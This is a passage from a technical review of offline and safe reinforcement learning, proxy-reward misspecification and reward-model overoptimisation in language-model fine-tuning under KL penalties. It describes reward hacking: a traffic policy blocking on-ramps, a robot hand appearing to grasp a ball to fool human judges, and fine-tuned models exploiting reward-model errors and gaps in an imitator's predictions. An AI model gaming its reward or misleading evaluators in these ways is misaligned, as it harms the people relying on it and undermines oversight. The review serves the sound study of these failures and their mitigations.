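A more concrete reason to prefer pessimism is that its bad case may be rarer. Suppose there are ten options and the data cover a random five of them well. For at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of five, the bound on the pessimistic rule's loss is smaller than the bound on the optimistic rule's. This is because the pessimistic rule needs plenty of data on only one good option, whereas the optimistic rule needs it on every bad option. This compares bounds rather than actual losses, but simulations showed the same pattern. With two options, each rule did best on half of the problems, and as the number of options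 grew, the pessimistic rule did best on nearly all of them.

The case for pessimism depends on why some actions have little data. If experts avoided them because they work badly, pessimism is right. Near a safety limit, however, people may avoid actions because they are risky, even though the most rewarding permitted policy lies there. Pessimism about reward could then rule out the best policy. Pessimism about cost is easier to defend there, because underestimating cost leads to a violation, not just a missed opportunity.

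### Staying near the data and lowering unseen values

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model trained on the dataset produces actions similar to the recorded ones. A second network adjusts them slightly, and the program takes the action with the highest estimated value. Limiting the choice to these actions gives the program fewer chances to pick one whose value is badly overestimated. BCQ worked better than ordinary methods but did not fully solve the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, the batch methods of the time failed to outperform that policy.

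Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead. During training it lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. In the simplest case, with a separate table entry for each state and action, each update lowers an action's value by

α × (π(a|s) / π_D(a|s) − 1),

where α sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose the data policy takes action A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the new policy takes each half the time. CQL lowers B's value by 1.5α and raises A's by 0.375α. The policy's average value falls by 0.5625α, which is α times the coverage coefficient minus one. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, for suitable α, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. The estimate for an individual action, such as A here, can still be too high.

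CQL measures distance from the data policy, so it has the weakness that Buckman and colleagues predicted for proximal methods. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with data from random behaviour on two simulated robots, and CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. Staying close to such a mixture means staying close to a policy that often acts at random. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) combined a penalty for leaving the data with a penalty on optimistic values, and reported that this compared well with the leading methods of the time on 32 benchmarks.

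Researchers still use CQL as a baseline and a starting point. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with CQL and four later extensions of it. But CQL is no longer a clear leader. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented a range of methods and compared them on nine datasets. No method did well on all of them. The best were ReBRAC, which led on five datasets for at least some amounts of testing, and IQL, which led on four. The researchers left CQL out of the unified algorithm they built from earlier methods because, they wrote, its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity".

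CQL does better on some tasks in other comparisons. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that CQL averages 77.5 across eight datasets of walking and running robots, compared with 76.6 for IQL, 75.9 for ReBRAC and 53.8 for imitation. But *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain imitation generally beats CQL on tasks where the program receives only camera images.

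Buckman and colleagues expected better measures of uncertainty to make proximal methods obsolete, but this had not happened by 2025. Among the proximal methods, ReBRAC maximises the critic's estimate with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, and IQL imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones with higher estimated advantages. MOPO, which penalises disagreement between several learned models of the environment, ranked sixth or lower out of ten methods on every dataset that did not involve walking or running. The theoretical advantage of an uncertainty penalty depends on measuring uncertainty well.

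Jackson and colleagues also found that many earlier results relied on trying many settings, testing the resulting policies in the real environment, and reporting the best, which the offline problem does not allow. On one dataset, some ReBRAC policies had lower average scores than others but higher best scores. At first, testing more policies with one episode each made the researchers more likely to choose one of these inferior policies, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

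An Amazon study shows how hard it is to judge a policy without running it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 65,088 records to decide how much to slow the machines that label packages, but did not run any of them in the warehouse. CQL had the best estimated long-run reward, 23% above the existing policy, but its estimated immediate reward was 114% lower. Across five training runs, the change in immediate reward ranged from +17% to −226%. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy's focus on long-term results, which may be right. However, their two long-run evaluations gave conflicting results for another method, TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to TD3. It scored 10% above the existing policy when evaluated by a critic trained on the logs, but below it in a learned simulator. Li and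 colleagues regard the agreement of both evaluations on CQL as evidence in its favour, but only a live test could confirm its advantage.

### Meeting a cost limit without testing

When the policy must also meet a cost limit, staying near the data can be the wrong kind of caution. If the policy that generated the data broke the limit, one that stays close to it probably will too. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines a penalty for leaving the data with an upper bound on cost.

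For each state and action in the data, COptiDICE estimates a ratio w, how often the new policy would reach that combination divided by how often it occurs in the data. The average of w × cost over the data estimates the new policy's cost. To get an upper bound, the method reweights the data to make this average as high as possible. The reweighted data must stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original data and still describe a consistent pattern of movement between states.

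Suppose w is 1 everywhere, 10% of the recorded steps have a cost of 1, and the rest have 0. The ordinary estimate is then 0.10. With ε = 0.01 and no restriction on movement between states, the worst reweighting raises the share of costly steps to 14.5%, so the upper bound is 0.145. If the cost limit were 0.10, a policy would pass only if its ordinary estimate were about 0.063 or lower. A larger ε makes the method more cautious.

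Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1, using datasets of 10 to 2,000 episodes. In one set of experiments, the data policy had a cost of 0.09, just inside the limit. A method that took the data at face value far exceeded the limit when data were scarce, and its reward was no better than the data policy's. Methods that stayed near the data improved on the data policy's reward and exceeded the limit by less, but staying near the data did not by itself ensure that they met it. COptiDICE kept to the limit much more strictly.

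In the other set, the policy that generated the data had a cost of 0.11, and every method without the upper bound broke the limit badly, including a version of COptiDICE that used the ordinary cost estimate. Only the full method generally met the limit, though it gave up some reward to do so when the datasets were very small. The penalty for leaving the data and the upper bound on cost therefore correct different errors. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit poor estimates, and the upper bound keeps an uncertain cost estimate from being treated as a safe one.

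The results were similar on simulated robots when 80% of the recorded episodes met the limit. Imitation was generally safe but earned little reward, and the version with the ordinary cost estimate often broke the limit. The full method earned significantly more reward than imitation and broke the limit less often than the other methods that sought higher reward. As the researchers raised the share of unsafe episodes in the data, both reward and cost rose for every method.

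COptiDICE has done less well in a later comparison. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRCORL, which learns how the data policy behaves using a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic samples. DRCORL trains a simpler and faster policy to stay close to that model. Its updates depend on a cost estimate, the upper bound from an ensemble of cost critics. When the estimate is well below the limit, the update only raises reward, and when it is well above, the update only lowers cost. In between, the update combines the two directions and removes the part of each that works against the other.

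The table shows results for four robots with a speed limit. A reward of 1 equals the best episode in the data, and a policy is safe if its cost, given in brackets, is at most 1. BCQ-Lag is BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier. CPQ uses conservative Q-learning to make its cost estimates pessimistic.

| Robot | Imitation | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | COptiDICE | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.99 (11.41) | 0.88 (0.89) |
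| Half-cheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.70) | 0.61 (0.00) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.14 (7.84) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.12 (2.34) | 0.74 (0.30) |

Only DRCORL met the limit on all four tasks, and it earned 5% to 12% less reward than imitation. COptiDICE broke the limit on three tasks, so an upper bound on estimated cost is not a reliable safeguard by itself. CPQ met the limit on three tasks, but on two of those it earned either almost nothing or less than the worst episode in the data. The comparison covers only four tasks, which DRCORL's developers chose, and they did not tune every competing method.

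Guo and colleagues also prove that a policy close to the data policy cannot have a much higher cost than the data policy. This bound is as loose as the one in the CPO example when the discount factor and KL divergence are the same. A tighter bound would not have helped on these four tasks, because imitating the data already led to costs between 4 and 19 times the limit.

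## Following a slightly wrong reward to the limit of achievable behaviour

In the cases so far, optimisers went wrong mostly because their estimates were wrong. In this case the only error is in the objective, and unlimited data would not remove it. The program maximises a proxy for the true reward, which reflects what its designers want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises at first and then falls as a program optimises the proxy.

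### Policies as points in a polytope

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The sum runs over all steps t, and γ is again the discount factor. A policy's expected total reward is then

J = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for one visit and the sum runs over all states and actions. Total reward is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. The occupancy measure includes the changes in state frequencies that trust-region surrogates ignore, so there is no approximation error here.

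A combination of frequencies is achievable only if none is negative and the discounted visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. These conditions are linear, so the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. On each face, some frequency is zero, meaning the policy never takes a particular action in a particular state. Because reward is linear in the frequencies, at least one corner has the highest reward.

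### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner alternates between a kitchen and a workshop, and on each visit it either vacuums or waits. Let x be the share of kitchen visits on which it vacuums, and y the share of workshop visits. The polytope is then a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The designer rewards the robot for the weight of what it picks up, which is 3 in the kitchen and 1 in the workshop. But in the workshop it picks up screws that the owner wants to keep, so the true reward for vacuuming there is −1. Over one visit to each room,

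proxy reward = 3x + y, and true reward = 3x − y.

Inside the square, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to move along (3, 1). The true reward rises fastest along (3, −1), which is 36.9 degrees away. The change in a reward from any step is the length of the step, times the length of the reward's vector, times the cosine of the angle between the step and that vector. The cosine is positive for any angle less than 90 degrees, so moving along (3, 1) raises the true reward too.

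The robot starts with a random policy at (0.5, 0.5) and moves in the direction (3, 1) until x reaches 1, at which point it vacuums on every kitchen visit. From there it can raise the proxy only by moving along the side of the square, which means vacuuming the workshop more often.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway to the side | 0.75 | 0.58 | 2.83 | 1.67 |
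| Reaches the side | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Highest proxy reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The true reward can fall along a face only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. Here the second angle is 18.4 degrees. If vacuuming the workshop had a true reward of 0.5 instead of −1, the true and proxy rewards would be only 9 degrees apart, so the true reward would rise all the way.

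With more states, the path meets many faces and bends at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. If a later step were steeper than the one before it, a straight line to the later step's end point would have been steeper than the earlier step. As the path turns further from the proxy's direction, the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

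However, the error starts before the robot reaches the edge. On the way there, the robot raised its share of workshop visits with vacuuming from 50% to 67%, which by itself lowered the true reward by 0.17. Larger gains in the kitchen outweighed this loss until no further gains were possible there. The best policy is to vacuum only the kitchen, which has a true reward of 3, while the highest true reward on the robot's path is 2.33. Unlike a cost limit, which marks what is allowed, the side of the square marks what is possible, so the robot cannot cross it.

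### How often the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in four kinds of small simulated environment: grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. In each environment, they drew two rewards at random and used one as the true reward and ten mixtures of the two as proxies, ranging from very close to the true reward to almost unrelated. They computed policies from the environment's exact transition probabilities, so there was no sampling noise.

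A parameter α set how hard the program optimised. One method added α times the entropy of the policy's choices, a measure of their randomness, to the reward. Another chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α), where Q(s, a) is the action's value under the best policy for the proxy. The policy is nearly random when α is large and approaches the best policy for the proxy as α approaches zero.

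The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This percentage depends on which proxies the researchers mixed, so it is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

In further tests they varied one feature at a time. The angle between the two rewards was the best predictor of how far the true reward fell, with a correlation of 0.29. The true reward also peaked later when the proxy was closer to it. Falls were slightly larger when the program gave more weight to future rewards and slightly smaller when more of the rewards were zero. The number of states made no clear difference. The angle explained only 8% of the variation, which is consistent with the geometry, because the outcome also depends on which faces the path meets. Most falls were small. Averaged over all runs in these tests, they were at most a few per cent of the gap between the worst and best policies.

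### Stopping before the fall

Suppose the designers do not know the true reward but do know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, some possible true reward makes an angle of φ + θ with the step. That reward falls if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of its vector, so the program should stop before the first step for which

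gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's vector.

The length counts only the part of the vector that lies along the polytope. In the robot example the length is √10, or 3.16, and with θ = 36.9 degrees the threshold is 1.90. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit of distance inside the square, which is above the threshold, so the robot continues. Along the side the gain falls to 1, which is below it, so the robot stops at (1, 0.67), where the true reward peaks.

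The robot would stop at the same point if the workshop floor were covered in dirt that mattered as much as the kitchen's. The true reward would then be 3x + 3y, which is 26.6 degrees from the proxy. Stopping would earn 5 and continuing would earn 6. The rule cannot distinguish this case from the one with the screws, because it uses only the proxy and the bound. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no policy on the path of steepest ascent has a higher worst-case true reward than the one where the rule stops.

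In the experiments, the researchers chose both rewards, so they could calculate the exact angle. With that angle, the rule prevented a fall in every run, but it had a major drawback. The ranges below cover the two ways of varying α.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median lost |
|---|---|---|
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grids with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Other grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
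| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

These averages include the runs in which stopping early increased the true reward, so in every type of environment, optimising the wrong reward fully was better on average than stopping early. The losses from stopping early were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the stopping rule mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

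In the comments on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader raised a related worry about a program that earns a proxy reward for moving Mario to the right in a video game. Early progress also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so if the true reward might be for falling into pits, training would have to stop before the program learned to jump over the first one. Another reader replied that a bound on the angle rules out rewards so opposed to the proxy. This is right, but the rule is then useful only if the bound is fairly tight.

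*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a program with a wrong proxy can still improve on the status quo if its capabilities are limited enough. This supports the general idea of limiting optimisation.

### More data and wider margins

More data of the same kind would not help the robot. It already has the exact weight of what it picks up in each room, and weighing the screws again will not reveal that the owner wants them. A margin against noise would not help either, because an ensemble of models trained on these weights would share the error, so their estimates would hardly differ. Early stopping is also a form of caution, but it guards against uncertainty over which of a range of possible rewards is the true one, rather than noise in the estimate of a single reward.

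Learning the reward from people does not necessarily solve the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behaviour, using a model of how people turn their preferences into actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the model's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at an angle of about 60 degrees or more to the true one, even when the program observes the person's policy exactly, as if it had unlimited data. This is a worst case, and prior knowledge about the reward might exclude it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that stronger assumptions about how people produce feedback reduce the error a designer can measure but may increase the error that comes from the assumptions being wrong.

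Evidence about the true reward does help. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that trains until the stopping rule applies, obtains a better approximation of the true reward, such as one based on expert judgement, and then continues training with a smaller angle θ. If θ eventually shrinks to zero, the procedure provably ends at the best policy. They have not tested it on a large problem.

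A bound that is too small gives no protection. If the robot's designer believed that θ was 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.55 and the robot would vacuum up the screws on every visit. Limits on how far a policy may move have the same weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that such a limit also caps the proxy's overestimate, but only if the designer knows from separate evidence how large the error can be at each distance.

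### Proxies that agree only on familiar behaviour

The angle is a sound measure of distance in that it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. *STARC* (2023) describes the family of measures to which it belongs, for which a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss. But John Wentworth objected in a comment on the blog post that real failures rarely involve a proxy that is close to the true reward everywhere. If a proxy is always within ε of the true value, maximising it loses at most 2ε. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm them, and the number of dead snakes became almost useless as a measure of what officials wanted. One of the paper's authors accepted much of this point. The angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so it can be large even between two rewards that agree on ordinary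 behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead measures how closely the proxy and true rewards correlate in the situations that an existing base policy encounters. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short journeys when cars behave like human drivers. A program that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving but left other cars waiting indefinitely.

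Their method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward:

penalty = σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ².

Here r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, both under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the coverage coefficient minus one, calculated from the two policies' occupancy measures. A high value suggests that the policy has moved to situations where the correlation may no longer hold, not that data are scarce. For the robot, r is 0.82 under the random policy, and the penalty would lead it to vacuum on 79% of workshop visits. Its true reward would be 2.21, compared with 2.33 for early stopping and 2.00 for full optimisation.

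The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. The KL penalty compares only the policies' action probabilities, not how often they reach each state.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
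| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty on all four tasks. The difference was largest for insulin, where small changes in each dose added up to very different glucose levels. However, these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer could not identify that strength without knowing the true reward.

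*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the worst reward that has an assumed correlation r with the proxy. The resulting policies had higher worst-case rewards than the policies of Laidlaw and colleagues. In a language-model test, using an ensemble of reward models raised true reward only slightly above the base policy's, which is further evidence that a margin based on disagreement does little to correct a wrong objective. The new method still needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the best one.

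## Fine-tuning a language model under a KL penalty

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of chatbots usually train a reward model on human judgements and fine-tune the chatbot to score well on it. Like the robot vacuum cleaner's reward, a reward model may leave out something people care about. It is also an estimate from limited data, and fine-tuning searches for the responses it rates highest, so all three causes of error can occur together. The usual safeguard is to penalise the chatbot's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this fine-tuning.

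### The penalised objective and its solution

To train a reward model, developers ask people which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

where r is the reward. A difference of 1 in reward means that 73% of choices favour the better response, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts a neural network's estimate r̂ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The choices are noisy. In two well-known projects that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite, annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

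Fine-tuning then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the price of one unit of KL divergence. For a single prompt, this equals the sum over all responses of

π(y) × [r̂(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r̂(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r̂ turns the objective into

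β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence. They also point out that without a penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response. The penalty therefore helps preserve variety even when the reward model is perfect, in addition to guarding against errors.

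A penalty acts as a soft limit. Each extra β of estimated reward multiplies a response's odds by e, or about 2.7, so any response the reference policy could give becomes likely if its estimated reward is high enough. The optimal policy has the highest estimated reward of any policy at least as close to the reference, which puts it at the edge of a region much like a trust region. However, the size of that region depends on the reward model as well as on β, since doubling all the model's scores has the same effect as halving β.

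### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from the reference. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they used PPO to train policies against the smaller models, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

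The estimated reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. This fall in true quality during continued improvement on the estimate is called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

gold reward = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants for each reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). On this formula, a policy that moves to about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak has lost everything it gained.

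Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher. More data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. This is good evidence that sparse data caused part of the problem.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, the expected gain in gold reward would be a fixed fraction of the estimated gain, the same fraction as in Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula, so it would rise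 more slowly than the estimate but never turn down.

Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward that a policy achieved at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. This result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Using a gold model also hides errors in human judgment, because its scores are defined as the truth. Human judges may prefer a response that only appears to be what they want, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same judges would train a reward model to reproduce the same mistake more precisely.

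### Later measurements

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy directly to the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. It does this by using the equation for r̂ above to express each difference in reward as a difference in β log(π/π_ref). Overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula of Gao and colleagues also describes DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

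Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can improve on the reference by more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With little data, moving further from the reference policy brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

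Experiments testing this used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each reward model could reach grew in line with √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. With realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, √log M still explained about 95%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so they leave out any errors that training adds.

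If the formula is right, more data helps only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget grow in step with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

### A rare response with an overestimated reward

Suppose the reference policy gives one response with a probability of one in a million. The response is no better than the others, but the reward model overestimates its reward by 14β and scores all the others correctly. Its weight in the solution is then 0.000001 × exp(14) = 1.2, compared with a total of 1 for all other responses. The new policy gives this response 1.2 / 2.2 = 55% of the time.

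The KL divergence of this policy is only about 6.9, so the penalty is about 6.9β. The estimated reward rises by 0.55 × 14β ≈ 7.6β, so the change looks worthwhile. The response's share of the probability is also very sensitive to the size of the error. It would be 2% with an overestimate of 10β and 98% with one of 18β.

The χ² divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus one, is by contrast about 300,000 here, mostly because the new policy gives one response 546,000 times as often as the reference policy did. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, and there is an 82% chance that this response is not among them. Each time the probability ratio becomes ten times larger, the amount of data needed to check the reward also grows tenfold, but the KL divergence grows by only 2.3 because it uses the logarithm of the ratio.

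Raising β by 40% would reduce the bad response's share to 2%, but it would also reduce the share of good responses. Suppose another response has a reference probability of 1% and really is better than the rest by three times the original β. Without the bad response, the original penalty would give it 17% of the probability, and the higher one only 8%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The example needed a KL divergence of 6.9, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of error almost no divergence is needed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. If the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average estimated reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

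Suppose the probability of an estimated reward above t is 1/t³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average estimated reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that gives responses scoring above 100,000 one time in 10,000 also raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of 0.0024. If those scores are errors, true quality hardly changes. By contrast, if estimated rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

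If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β falls. The theorem about heavy tails establishes only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. Such policies cannot exist if the reward used in training has an upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token strings with both models and 16,000 chatbot responses with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, though one test of Starling on random strings was ambiguous. They also used an optimiser to search for text that Starling would overrate. The best text it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence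 of 13, and would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

These tests measured rewards rather than errors, but light-tailed rewards make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. The assumption of independence is less secure, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. The curves of Gao and colleagues support that doubt, because gold rewards fell in a way that independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain. Light tails may therefore protect against the extreme failure described in the theorem, but they do not prevent ordinary overoptimisation.

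### A reference policy that only predicts people

The reference policy has so far been a safe starting point, but a language model before fine-tuning mainly predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to a model's predictions of people while being far from how people actually behave. Suppose people never take some action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1%. A new policy can then take the action 1% of the time without any KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from people is infinite.

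A good imitator leaves such gaps whenever it faces something new, because it does not know enough to rule actions out. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that averages over all computable models of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any model in this average, there is a second one that behaves identically until some event first happens and then maximises reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second model's weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first's, and data from before the event do not change this ratio because both models fit them equally well. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits over its lifetime.

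The bound depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the reward, not on how careful the people being imitated were. More data does not help much, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extraordinarily slowly as data accumulates. Other distances are not obviously better, since Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting total variation distance would work worse than limiting KL divergence, even with a perfect imitation of people.

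The theorem concerns an ideal imitator and a very capable optimiser, and the researchers say current systems are too weak to show the exact failure. They fine-tuned a language model against the predictions of Mixtral, an open model then near the state of the art. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the fine-tuned model exploited this, with results the researchers describe as bad but not catastrophic. The theory also requires that policies with nearly the highest reward be simple, which the experiment did not establish. The researchers propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet has a practical way to build one at this scale.

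### Penalising lost coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the χ² divergence in the penalty itself because it limits how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The average error on the new policy's responses is at most about √C times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, where C is the coverage coefficient. In the example of the rare response, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.014β, so the reward model would look excellent in a test on ordinary responses. The average error under the new policy is 7.6β, which is 546 times as large and equal to this bound, since √C is also 546.

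Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref).

In effect, this adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. A response's probability can then grow at most roughly in proportion to its estimated reward divided by β, rather than exponentially. The overestimate of 14β would raise the rare response's probability from one in a million to about 12 in a million.

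At the same β, χPO is also more cautious about good responses. It would give the response that deserves an extra 3β about 3% of the probability, compared with 17% under the KL penalty alone. But with β cut to one fifth, χPO would give the good response about 13% and still give the bad one less than 0.01%.

The theoretical guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy of interest. With a suitable β, the reward lost relative to that policy is at most a constant times

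√(C × log(number of candidate policies) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons and C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy alone. The guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage among all the policies it might choose. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO does badly for every β, because low values let it pursue an error on an unseen response and high values keep it too close to the reference.

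The guarantee requires that the candidate policies include the best one under the new penalty, that the comparisons come from the reference policy, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee when preferences may take any form, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The best β depends on C, which the developer does not know. The constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and if rewards run from 0 to 5, it includes a factor of about 22,000.

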